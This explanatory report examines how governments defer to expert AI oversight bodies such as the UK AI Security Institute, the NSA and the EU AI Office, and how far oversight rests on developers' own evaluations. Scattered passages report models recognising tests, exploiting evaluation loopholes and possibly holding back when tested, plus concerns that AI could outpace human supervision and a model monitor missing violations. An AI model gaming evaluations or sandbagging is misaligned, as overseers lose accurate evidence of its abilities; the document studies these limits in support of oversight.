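# Deference and concentrated authority in expert AI oversight bodies

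## What does it mean to defer to an expert oversight body?

Governments oversee advanced AI through several organisations, most of which employ nobody who can test a model. An expert body is the organisation with much greater technical capability than the others, and a relying body is one that makes or approves a decision based on the expert body's work. Epistemic deference occurs when the relying body adopts the expert body's judgement instead of forming its own, because it thinks the expert body knows better. People defer to surgeons and structural engineers in this way every day, usually with good results. In government, deference can also move a decision away from the people who are legally accountable for it.

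Suppose a welfare ministry wants to use a new AI model to answer claimants' questions and draft decision letters. By law, the minister decides whether the model is safe enough for this use. Nobody in the ministry can test it, but the government's AI institute can. The institute's staff have written a sixty-page report, and in its summary they call the remaining risk acceptable. An official attaches the summary to a one-page submission, and the minister signs.

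The ministry's helplessness is realistic. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that most of the organisations involved in British policing cannot scrutinise vendors' claims at all. They did not conduct a survey, so they don't give the number of public bodies in this position.

### What the signature could mean

If the minister had treated the institute's report as advice, officials would have considered it alongside the developer's documents and another ministry's experience, and reached a view they could defend without citing the institute.

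Reliance gives the expert's assessment more weight than that but leaves responsibility with the body that relies on it. Regulators of medical products have developed this idea in the most detail. IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), guidance from an international forum of device regulators, adopts the World Health Organization's definition, under which a regulator gives "significant weight" to a trusted body's assessment in reaching its own decision and remains "independent, responsible and accountable" for the result. Singapore's regulator, one of the forum's examples, shortens its review of a device that a recognised foreign authority has already approved. It still checks that the intended use in Singapore is essentially the same as the use the foreign authority approved. It can ask for more information, and it makes the final decision.

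A ministry that relied on the institute in this sense would have to check whether the institute tested the same version that is on offer, and whether anyone tested it on the job it will do for claimants. The ministry would not need a machine-learning team to check either.

IMDRF also describes recognition, in which a regulator accepts another's decision with little or no review of its own. The accepting regulator should still have evidence that meeting the other's requirements is enough to meet its own. It therefore makes a judgement about the body that assessed the product, even if it doesn't assess the product itself.

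The minister in the example did none of this. Nobody at the ministry compared version numbers or read the sixty pages. The ministry believes the model is safe enough only because the institute's staff think so, which is epistemic deference. From outside, this looks the same as reliance, because in both cases the minister signs off on someone else's findings. But if the institute had tested last month's version by mistake, a ministry that was relying on the institute rather than deferring to it would have had some chance of noticing.

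Legal delegation transfers the right to decide through a statute or other formal act. The example involves no such transfer. Courts can enforce this distinction while paying little attention to how much thought goes into an approval, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone carriers to subsidise services for rural and poor households, among others. A private non-profit company estimates what the subsidies will cost, and the FCC uses the estimates to set the carriers' rate. The challengers said that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures.

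The Court replied that how often the agency revised the company's recommendations did not matter legally, because they could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". The justices relied on two older coal cases. In 1936 the Court had struck down a statute that let certain coal producers set hours and wages for the rest of their industry. In 1940 it upheld one that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which an agency could approve, reject or modify.

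The justices also explained why a high approval rate proves little. The FCC might be inattentive, as the challengers said, but it might also have settled its differences with the company privately beforehand, or given the company such a narrow task that there was little to dispute. The appeals court, by contrast, had thought the handover to the company was probably unlawful in itself, and held it unconstitutional in combination with Congress's broad grant of power to the FCC, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s case note, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The doctrine is American and concerns private parties, so it would not apply to a ministry and a state institute, but the minister's signature would easily meet its standard.

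### Formal and real authority

The minister gave up what economists call real authority. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They point out that a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but a poorly informed superior does better to approve the subordinate's proposal than to risk picking something worse.

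The minister keeps full formal authority and could refuse to sign at any time. But a refusal needs a reason, and the ministry's only source of reasons about the model is the institute's report. If the institute had found the model unacceptable, the minister would have refused. Because the decision follows the institute's finding either way, the institute has real authority over it.

The minister loses control only over the safety question, and still decides whether to spend the money and which claimants get a human caseworker instead. Aghion and Tirole had in mind firms where subordinates steer proposals towards their own benefit, but even an institute with no agenda or desire for power would gain the same control over a ministry that cannot check its work.

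### What an AI evaluation is, and who carries one out

An AI evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what a model can do, or how well its safeguards hold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body with no legal power to compel access to models, set out the main techniques in its first months, under its original name. The AI Safety Institute (2024) listed four:

- automated question sets, which give a broad but shallow picture of a model's abilities
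- red-teaming, in which experts spend time with a model probing its capabilities and trying to break its safeguards
- human uplift studies, which compare the harm people could do with the model's help with what they could do using existing tools such as web search
- tests of agents, meaning systems that make longer plans and act semi-autonomously with tools such as a web browser

In one early exercise, its researchers asked a series of language models 101 microbiology questions. Accuracy rose steeply, from about 5% for models from 2021 to 60% for those from 2023. Somebody has to judge separately how dangerous a model that scores 60% is, because the test does not measure that.

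The institute's staff wrote that their evaluations were not comprehensive, that they did not aim to designate any system "safe", and that they were not responsible for release decisions. Their priorities were misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards. They did not list everyday errors, such as misstating somebody's housing benefit. If a ministry treated a report of this kind as clearance for its own use of a system, it would be assuming a judgement that the testers had declined to make.

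Several kinds of organisation produce evaluations or act on them:

- State institutes, such as AISI and its American counterpart CAISI (the testing centre at the US standards agency NIST), give governments a technical capacity of their own.
- Security agencies hold secret knowledge of threats, which matters most when the test concerns hacking or weapons.
- Regulators have legal powers to permit, restrict or punish, and may or may not employ anyone who can test a model.
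- Company evaluation teams work inside the developers, close to the models and on the payroll of the firm that wants to release them.
- Independent evaluators are specialists outside both government and the developers; CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a 2026 commentary from a think tank on transatlantic policy, gives as examples METR in Berkeley, which tests whether models can replicate themselves, and Apollo Research in London, which looks for deceptive behaviour.

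### Why outsiders struggle to check the results

Checking a finding usually means repeating the test, which requires access to the model. Developers generally decide who gets pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test a model before its release. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments use only public information and public products. When developers grant more access, they do so through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence when the work happens, what it covers and what is published. The paper's authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who have an interest in wider access but have also dealt with developers as evaluators.

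Even successful oversight can be hard for outsiders to check. CEPA reports that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before release. Outsiders now have no unfixed model to examine, and so they cannot see what the testers missed.

The AI Safety Institute also kept the details of its testing methods confidential to prevent manipulation. This is sensible, since a developer who knows the questions can train a model to answer them, but it means readers cannot tell whether the questions were any good. According to the CEPA commentary, though, AISI has published methods and findings on Inspect, its open-source evaluation platform. Both accounts could be right if the software is public and the most sensitive questions are not. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) describes a harder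 version of the problem in diplomacy and intelligence work, where states have strategic reasons to hide what they test and how, and developers face commercial pressure to keep failures quiet.

An outsider with full access and every test question would still need people who could use them. The AI Security Institute advertises more than 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and few public bodies could match that. Relins and Birks consider the ability to evaluate general-purpose AI in working conditions among the scarcest in the field, and want to pool it in a single national body for policing. They acknowledge that this body "risks becoming the only body positioned to evaluate those evaluations". To address this, they propose publishing methods and reasoning in enough detail for researchers, journalists and others to scrutinize. This works only if some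 of those people have the skill that Relins and Birks consider so scarce.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor's accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it, or as users change their habits. Relins and Birks conclude that authorising one version of a model therefore provides no information about later versions.

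Experts face some of the same difficulty. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Much of what public services want from these models also has no agreed standard for a right answer. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 experiment in which a researcher, Rein, chose programming tasks because a computer could check the results, yet much of the code that passed was still unfit for use. Summaries of safeguarding cases don't have even that automatic check.

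### Error, mandate and capture

Two things can go wrong when the minister signs. One is simple error. Suppose the institute's testers never tried the model on questions about disability payments, and it gets them wrong. The ministry will not catch this, since it deferred to the institute because it lacked the capacity to check the model itself. Every other department that signed because of the same report has the same fault in its system, and the departments will probably learn of it from claimants.

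The other worry applies even if the institute makes no mistakes. Suppose its staff correctly find that the model misstates an entitlement in one letter out of 500. Whether that is tolerable depends on who receives the wrong letters, how easily they can appeal, and how often overworked clerks make the same mistake now. That judgment should be made by someone voters can remove. If the institute's technical summary calls the error rate "acceptable", the testers have already made the judgment without a mandate to do so.

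The judgement begins even earlier, with the choice of what to test. The AI Security Institute lists freedom from conflicts of interest "in choosing which risks to evaluate for" among the merits of independent evaluation. This is a real merit, since the alternative is for developers to choose the tests for their own systems, but an independent evaluator still has to decide whose harms to look for.

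The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that knowing more gives someone the right to rule, and Rost (2026) takes up the phrase in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. One can reply with the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons they already have. On that view, the ministry need not understand the institute's reasoning, so long as the institute's record is good. But Rost notes that Raz limited the claim to cases where people can still judge the authority's performance for themselves. A ministry that cannot detect the institute's errors will struggle to assess its record, so the possibility of undetected errors weakens the best argument for letting the institute's word settle the matter. Rost is mainly concerned with rule by a hypothetical superintelligence, whereas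 the gap between a ministry and an institute is far narrower, and the ministry could close some of it by hiring.

Better tests would reduce the errors but would not resolve the question of mandate. A minister could resolve it, at least for that risk, by setting the tolerable error rate before testing began, but the measurement could still be wrong.

Capture is a different problem, in which a regulator's decisions bend towards the interests or outlook of those it regulates. It requires no gap in expertise. A regulator whose engineers are as good as the company's may still go easy on the company, because its engineers hope to work there or have come to see the problem as the company does. The minister in the example lacks the expertise but is under nobody's influence. Relins and Birks use the term "capture" more broadly. They want their proposed body to be independent of vendors, of police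 forces that have already spent the money, and of a government that has promised savings from AI.

Capture and deference can still combine. If a developer's outlook had biased the institute's report, a ministry that deferred to it would unknowingly carry that bias into its own decision. According to CEPA's commentary, AISI's recruitment from DeepMind and other leading labs helped build trust with companies. Anyone worried about capture would look at that recruitment first, although it is not evidence on its own that a shared background has changed any finding.

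## Which public bodies hold expertise on AI, and who relies on them?

AISI is a close real-world counterpart to the institute that advised the welfare ministry. Three other public bodies have comparable expertise or are supposed to build it. CAISI is the American testing centre. The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and in June 2026 the President gave it a leading role in judging AI models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. The four bodies differ greatly in what they can make a developer do.

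| Body | Where it sits | Route to an unreleased model | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK science and technology department | Agreements with developers | None |
| CAISI | NIST, in the US Commerce Department | Agreements with developers | None |
| NSA | US Department of War | Voluntary access under a presidential order | The order gives it no power to block a release |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | No routine testing before release | Can demand documents and access; the Commission can fine |

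### AISI's resources and its weak point

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On its website, AISI lists funding of £66 million per financial year, about 100 technical staff, and priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. DSIT (2026) states in its annual report that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These are all the British government's claims about its own institute, though developers could easily contradict a false claim about access.

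According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget allocated another £500 million to frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Because this is a single sum for all of these purposes, AISI's share is unclear.

In mid-2026 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, so the institute's findings had a direct route to the top of government. A prime minister who doubted a finding would have had to get a second opinion from someone other than the usual adviser. Developers use the findings too, and AISI's staff say that their privileged access lets them support companies' own safety decisions. A developer is much better placed than a minister to check a finding, because it can rerun the test.

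AISI's access to new AI models depends on goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation would change this. DSIT's annual report lists ten principal risks to the department's work as of March 2026, including the unplanned closure of a research university and long outages of public websites. The list does not include losing early access to new AI models, which happened six months later because of a decision in Washington.

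### How Executive Order 14409 divides the work

CAISI also depends on developers' goodwill. Its parent agency, NIST, sets technical standards but is not a regulator. CAISI had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, those agreements did not cover every frontier developer and did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

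Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the central technical judgement to the NSA instead. The order is about models that are good at hacking. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a sequence:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the agency that defends civilian government networks) get 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of how capable AI models are at cyber operations.
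2. The Director of the NSA determines the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology assistant and the head of CISA, plus others from the Department of War as appropriate.
3. A developer that wants to take part can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation.
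4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

Developers take part voluntarily, and under the order none of this may be read as a licensing or preclearance requirement. The 30 days are counted back from the first sharing with partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release may come much later.

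The wording leaves some doubt about how much the NSA's Director decides. "Such a determination" comes right after the description of the threshold, so it clearly covers the threshold, but it may or may not cover the verdict on each model. This may matter little in practice, because whoever controls a secret test and sets its pass mark has already decided most of the verdicts.

The lead agencies must consult NIST about the scheme's overall design, but the Director does not have to consult it about the threshold. CAISI's testers are among the few people in the civilian government who could argue with the NSA about a benchmark, yet the order does not guarantee them a part in setting the threshold.

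The duty to consult is also not very demanding. The Director must hear the other officials but does not have to persuade them, and nobody has to publish what they said. CISA has engineers who could form their own view if they saw the results, but an official without such staff would have little information beyond the NSA's account. These conditions favor epistemic deference, but the consultation is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone defers.

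Organisations much further from the testing will also depend on the label. The order directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A rural hospital will not see the classified tests and could misread the label. The tests measure a model's capability in cyber operations, so the label marks a model as powerful and possibly dangerous. It does not show that the model is reliable, and it does not cover risks outside cyber security, such as help with biological weapons.

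The Congressional Research Service adds that developers may decline to take part, officials may draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear who has the resources for technical jobs such as benchmarking. The NSA keeps its staffing and budget secret, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether it has those resources. Officials finalised the testing framework in August, but CBS News reported in September that they had not published it.

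By July the administration was apparently doing more than the order describes. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that it was dictating which companies and other bodies could have the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites a White House official as saying that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true, because a government can press a company about who gets a model early without approving its release. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers would presumably consider that suspension when deciding whether to volunteer for the framework.

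### Seventeen days without early access

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Summarising the story in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and links it to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. If that is right, AISI may have first got access to those models when the public did.

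American officials gave two reasons. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) explains that they wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners. A senior official also told Politico that the developers are American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Only the first reason stops applying once US systems are secure. The second is also hard to reconcile with what the minister told the Lords in June about early access to Mythos and Fable, unless American agencies had gone first on those occasions too.

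This was AISI's second setback in a month. The Financial Times had already reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from the institute, and Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey raised the report with the Prime Minister in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. It is less clear whether the White House was involved in that earlier refusal.

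The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind, so American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with their own government. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) presents this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the interruption itself may have been longer or shorter.

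The episode is some evidence that US officials do not defer to AISI. If they had been content to adopt the institute's judgement, they would not have needed to finish their own review first. But they may not have doubted its competence, since the reasons they gave were about security and nationality. The companies' compliance is not evidence that they defer to the US government's technical judgement, because a developer can do what the White House asks out of fear of the consequences of refusing.

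AISI is independent of the companies, but its work before release also requires a foreign government's tolerance. British ministers who rely on AISI therefore depend on that tolerance too, as does any other country that relies on AISI because it cannot test models itself.

### What the EU can compel

European law gives the AI Office the power that AISI lacks. Under the AI Act of 2024, the Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose AI model. If the Office can't tell from the documents whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale danger from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model. The Commission can request access for this purpose, including to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set these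 enforcement powers to begin on 2 August 2026.

A White House request like September's would not excuse a developer from this duty in Europe. But the Act does not require approval before a model's release, so the Office has no equivalent of the early access AISI gets by agreement.

The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, and the Commission planned for 60 members. The panel advises the Office on which models carry systemic risk, helps it develop evaluation methods, and can send it a "qualified alert" about a particular model. The Commission may evaluate the model after an alert but does not have to, so it keeps formal authority. Panel members must be independent of AI developers, which is a sensible guard against capture but excludes many of the people who know the newest models best.

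National authorities can also call on the panel's experts, so 27 member states could come to rely on one pool of scientists. It is not yet clear whether they or the Commission will defer to it. The enforcement powers are four months old, and a pattern would only show after a fair number of alerts, including some that the Commission rejected.

### Shared software

Part of AISI's influence abroad comes from Inspect, its open-source evaluation platform. In outline, a user supplies a set of tasks, a procedure by which the model attempts them (perhaps with a web browser or other tools), and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect then runs the tasks and keeps a log. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, use Inspect, but don't name any. DSIT calls it an international reference point for AI evaluations.

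Of everything AISI produces, Inspect is probably the easiest to use without deferring to anyone. An institute that runs it can read the code, write its own tasks, and reach the opposite conclusion from AISI about a model.

Evaluators that share Inspect risk making the same errors. If a fault in the software cut off a model's attempts too early, every evaluator running that version would underrate the model in the same way, and their agreement would look like confirmation. The risk grows if they also borrow ready-made tasks and scoring rules, because they then share somebody else's idea of what counts as success. However, a widely used open tool has more people looking for faults in it, and a common format makes it much easier for one institute to rerun another's test. A list of Inspect's users would therefore show little about how much they depend on AISI. It would be more useful to know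 how many of them write their own tasks.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect to become the industry standard and AISI to help set the requirements for firms that evaluate AI used in critical national infrastructure. Britain's accreditation service could then certify the firms that meet them. This would give AISI's approach more influence than a free tool does, because firms would have to follow the requirements to win the work even if they thought them mistaken. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the proposal goes beyond AISI's current remit and would need a deliberate political decision.

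### The letter of 29 November

The closest thing to documented deference involves Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister. On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors sent him a four-page letter, which the institute published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day he read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, the committee of MPs that questions prime ministers. The transcript is in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), by Liam Byrne, the MP who had asked about AI.

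In one passage the directors wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that it is highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. In the other they said they believed that, if development continues as it is, AI could outpace people's ability to supervise and control it and so could do serious harm, though they were still "highly uncertain" about this. They also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), which carried a Reuters report.

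*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site, describes the letter's evidence at greater length. Some of it came from AISI's own tests, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it was also shown the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). Other figures came from the companies. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

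Burnham arguably deferred. He presented the directors' conclusion to MPs as the country's situation ("That is where we find ourselves today"), and Downing Street probably could not have checked it between Sunday and Monday. He told the committee that his intervention "has come from the AI Security Institute".

But in the same answer he credited the AI companies and other leaders. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, before the letter arrived, and had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. Byrne notes that a report from MPs had set out many of the same principles two weeks earlier. Burnham also announced four principles for international agreement and a new Cabinet committee on AI, which his staff are unlikely to have put together overnight. Most likely, he took the assessment of the risk largely on trust,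 and the letter supported a policy already in preparation.

Burnham's sources were also less independent than they look. If Faisal's account is right, AISI's directors relied partly on figures from the companies whose leaders Burnham was telephoning. If Anthropic had overestimated how much of its research AI now leads, he could have heard the same mistake from both AISI and the company, and he might have taken the repetition as confirmation.

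After reading out the letter's passage on AI building AI, Burnham added that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript shows this as his own remark, but within a day The Straits Times had attributed it to AISI's letter. Without any action by AISI, the report gave a politician's comment the institute's authority. Its readers would think AISI had vouched for a claim that its directors, at least in the quoted passage, had treated as highly uncertain.

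Burnham has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. If governments adopt the proposals mainly because AISI wrote them, that would be deference on a much larger scale. So far there is evidence that other countries are interested in AISI's work. After it tested Mythos in April, Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from it (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Countries that want to learn how AISI tests models may also want to check its results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar organisations, often with British help, and those with enough staff and access could do so.

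British MPs have found it harder to get access to the institute. The Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, on 7 September asking for an urgent meeting. The committee had first asked in July, but its request was not confirmed until that week. Until MPs can question AISI's testers, they have to judge its work from what it publishes and what ministers choose to read out.

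## How far does oversight rest on AI companies' own evaluations?

AISI's directors took some of the figures in their letter from AI companies, and most other people have even less evidence of their own. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests and the risks its staff found. For some of the most serious risks, outsiders have little other evidence. In those cases, the developer's evaluation team is the expert body, and public bodies have to decide how far to trust a company's account of its own product.

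### The biology judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, after judging that it had not crossed the higher of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wrote both thresholds itself and explains them in its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic already treated several Claude models as having reached CB-1, so only CB-2 was in doubt.

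Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which scientists worked with Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, presumably as safer stand-ins for weapons work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentator's review of the system card, quotes the main results. Graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model. The figure for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic's staff concluded that the model was bad at identifying which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

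The model apparently saved experts much more time than its predecessor had, although differences between the teams may explain some of the gap. But it did not get them to a workable plan. Anthropic had to decide which result mattered more for CB-2, and it also did all the work that led up to that decision.

| Step | Who did it | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the tests | Anthropic | An outsider could design different tests, but would need Anthropic's materials to use the same ones |
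| Run the tests | Anthropic, with the scientists who took part | Only if Anthropic grants access to a version without the usual biology safeguards |
| Grade the work | Graders in Anthropic's exercise | Only with the participants' full reports, which are probably too sensitive to publish |
| Judge whether the model crossed CB-2 | Anthropic | Yes, but only from the figures Anthropic chose to publish |
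| Write the public account | Anthropic | No, because an outsider has not seen the evidence that was left out |

The main obstacle to rerunning the tests is getting permission. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but it has strong biology safeguards, so a scientist who tried the exercise on it would mostly be measuring those. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, and Anthropic decides who gets it. A laboratory that wanted to check the CB-2 finding would therefore need Anthropic's approval, and it is unclear whether checking the company's work would qualify.

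Outsiders can repeat the judgement itself, at least in principle, and Mowshowitz did. He agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but asked what higher score would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion, and doubted that the method would predict a sudden jump in capability. He thinks these decisions are "ultimately a function of vibes", though most turn out well. Anthropic doesn't claim much more precision, and wrote in September that it held its judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

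The company can also revise the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its safety policy. It is hard to hold a company to a limit that has no number and that the company can rewrite, although an update may well make the limit stricter or clearer.

Mowshowitz's agreement about biology is weak evidence that Anthropic was right, because he was working from Anthropic's own results. He rejected the company's decision on a separate threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, where he could also cite an outside evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a few days earlier. By his account, METR estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three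 times as fast.

The outside tests of Mythos 5.2 that Mowshowitz lists dealt with risks other than biology. METR looked at AI research, and the system card covers AISI's testing in its chapter on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic let outsiders test a near-final version for risks such as autonomy but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical or biological risk. A second assessment of the biology finding would have given commentators something to compare with the company's figures.

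Another reader found a gap in the card but could not fill it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines what Anthropic disclosed about Mythos 5.2 noticing that it was being tested. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, or even in which direction. Outsiders cannot easily work this out, because the audit used tools that read the model's internal states. The audit was not about biology, but a model that recognised a biology test might hold back on it.

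### Why companies test their own models

There are good reasons for developers to lead the evaluation of their own models. Their staff can test a model throughout training, with its safeguards removed, and can examine its internals. They know how they trained it and where earlier versions failed. They can also handle material that nobody should publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The risk of misuse is an especially strong reason for secrecy in biology, where a full account of the best answers might itself be dangerous. Outsiders have less reason to accept claims of commercial sensitivity on trust, because this secrecy also protects a company from embarrassment and competition.

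Evaluators also need to work quickly. METR published pre-release summaries for four Claude models between 9 June and 9 November 2026. If an evaluator had needed six months for each model, customers would have stopped using the models before its reports came out.

METR's work shows how hard it is to evaluate a model without information from the company that built it. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged from the available evidence that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic and background knowledge of earlier models, and used its own tests only as a supplement. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire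 and an interview with a staff member.

This was probably the best way to get an accurate answer in the time available, but it made correlated errors more likely. If one of Anthropic's benchmarks had understated the model's ability, METR could have repeated the mistake in good faith.

The case against company-led evaluation is that the evaluators work for a company that makes money by releasing the model. If Anthropic had found that Mythos 5.2 crossed CB-2, it would presumably have faced more expensive safeguards or a delay. This incentive could affect an evaluation without anyone falsifying a result, because staff choose how many experts to recruit, how much time the model gets, and how to interpret mixed results. In the assessment of Mythos 5.1, only three experts gave feedback on how far the model could help with chemical weapons, so the choice of experts could easily have affected the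 answer.

None of this is evidence that Anthropic skewed the Mythos 5.2 decision. It published the participants' statements about how much they had needed the model, which a company trying only to reassure readers might have left out. Companies' monitoring of their own systems has also had weaknesses, including one that Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But the unflattering results a company publishes don't show how many it leaves out. To estimate that, someone outside the company has to see the unpublished evidence.

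### What outside evaluators saw and who paid them

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the company had removed from the version the public would read.

METR had much less access in the pre-release tests of 2026. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) worked unpaid and had ten business days of API access, which let it send the model tasks over a network and read the answers. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. METR also wrote that the work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. A minister's adviser who saw METR's name in the system card could easily miss that sentence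 and mistake the test for a second opinion on the release.

METR (2026) worked on Mythos 5.2 under similar terms, also unpaid. It made its observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, using an early snapshot of the model. METR discloses all of this, but a reader who skips the details might assume it tested the finished product.

Anthropic kept more control over reviews of its risk reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version, and Anthropic had the right to redact or block their review. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process, which counts in Anthropic's favour. However, a veto can affect a review even if nobody uses it, because the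 reviewers know that harsh findings might never appear.

Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October 2026. A METR team would get access similar to an employee's and publish its own risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team had six members and that the company could not veto their conclusions.

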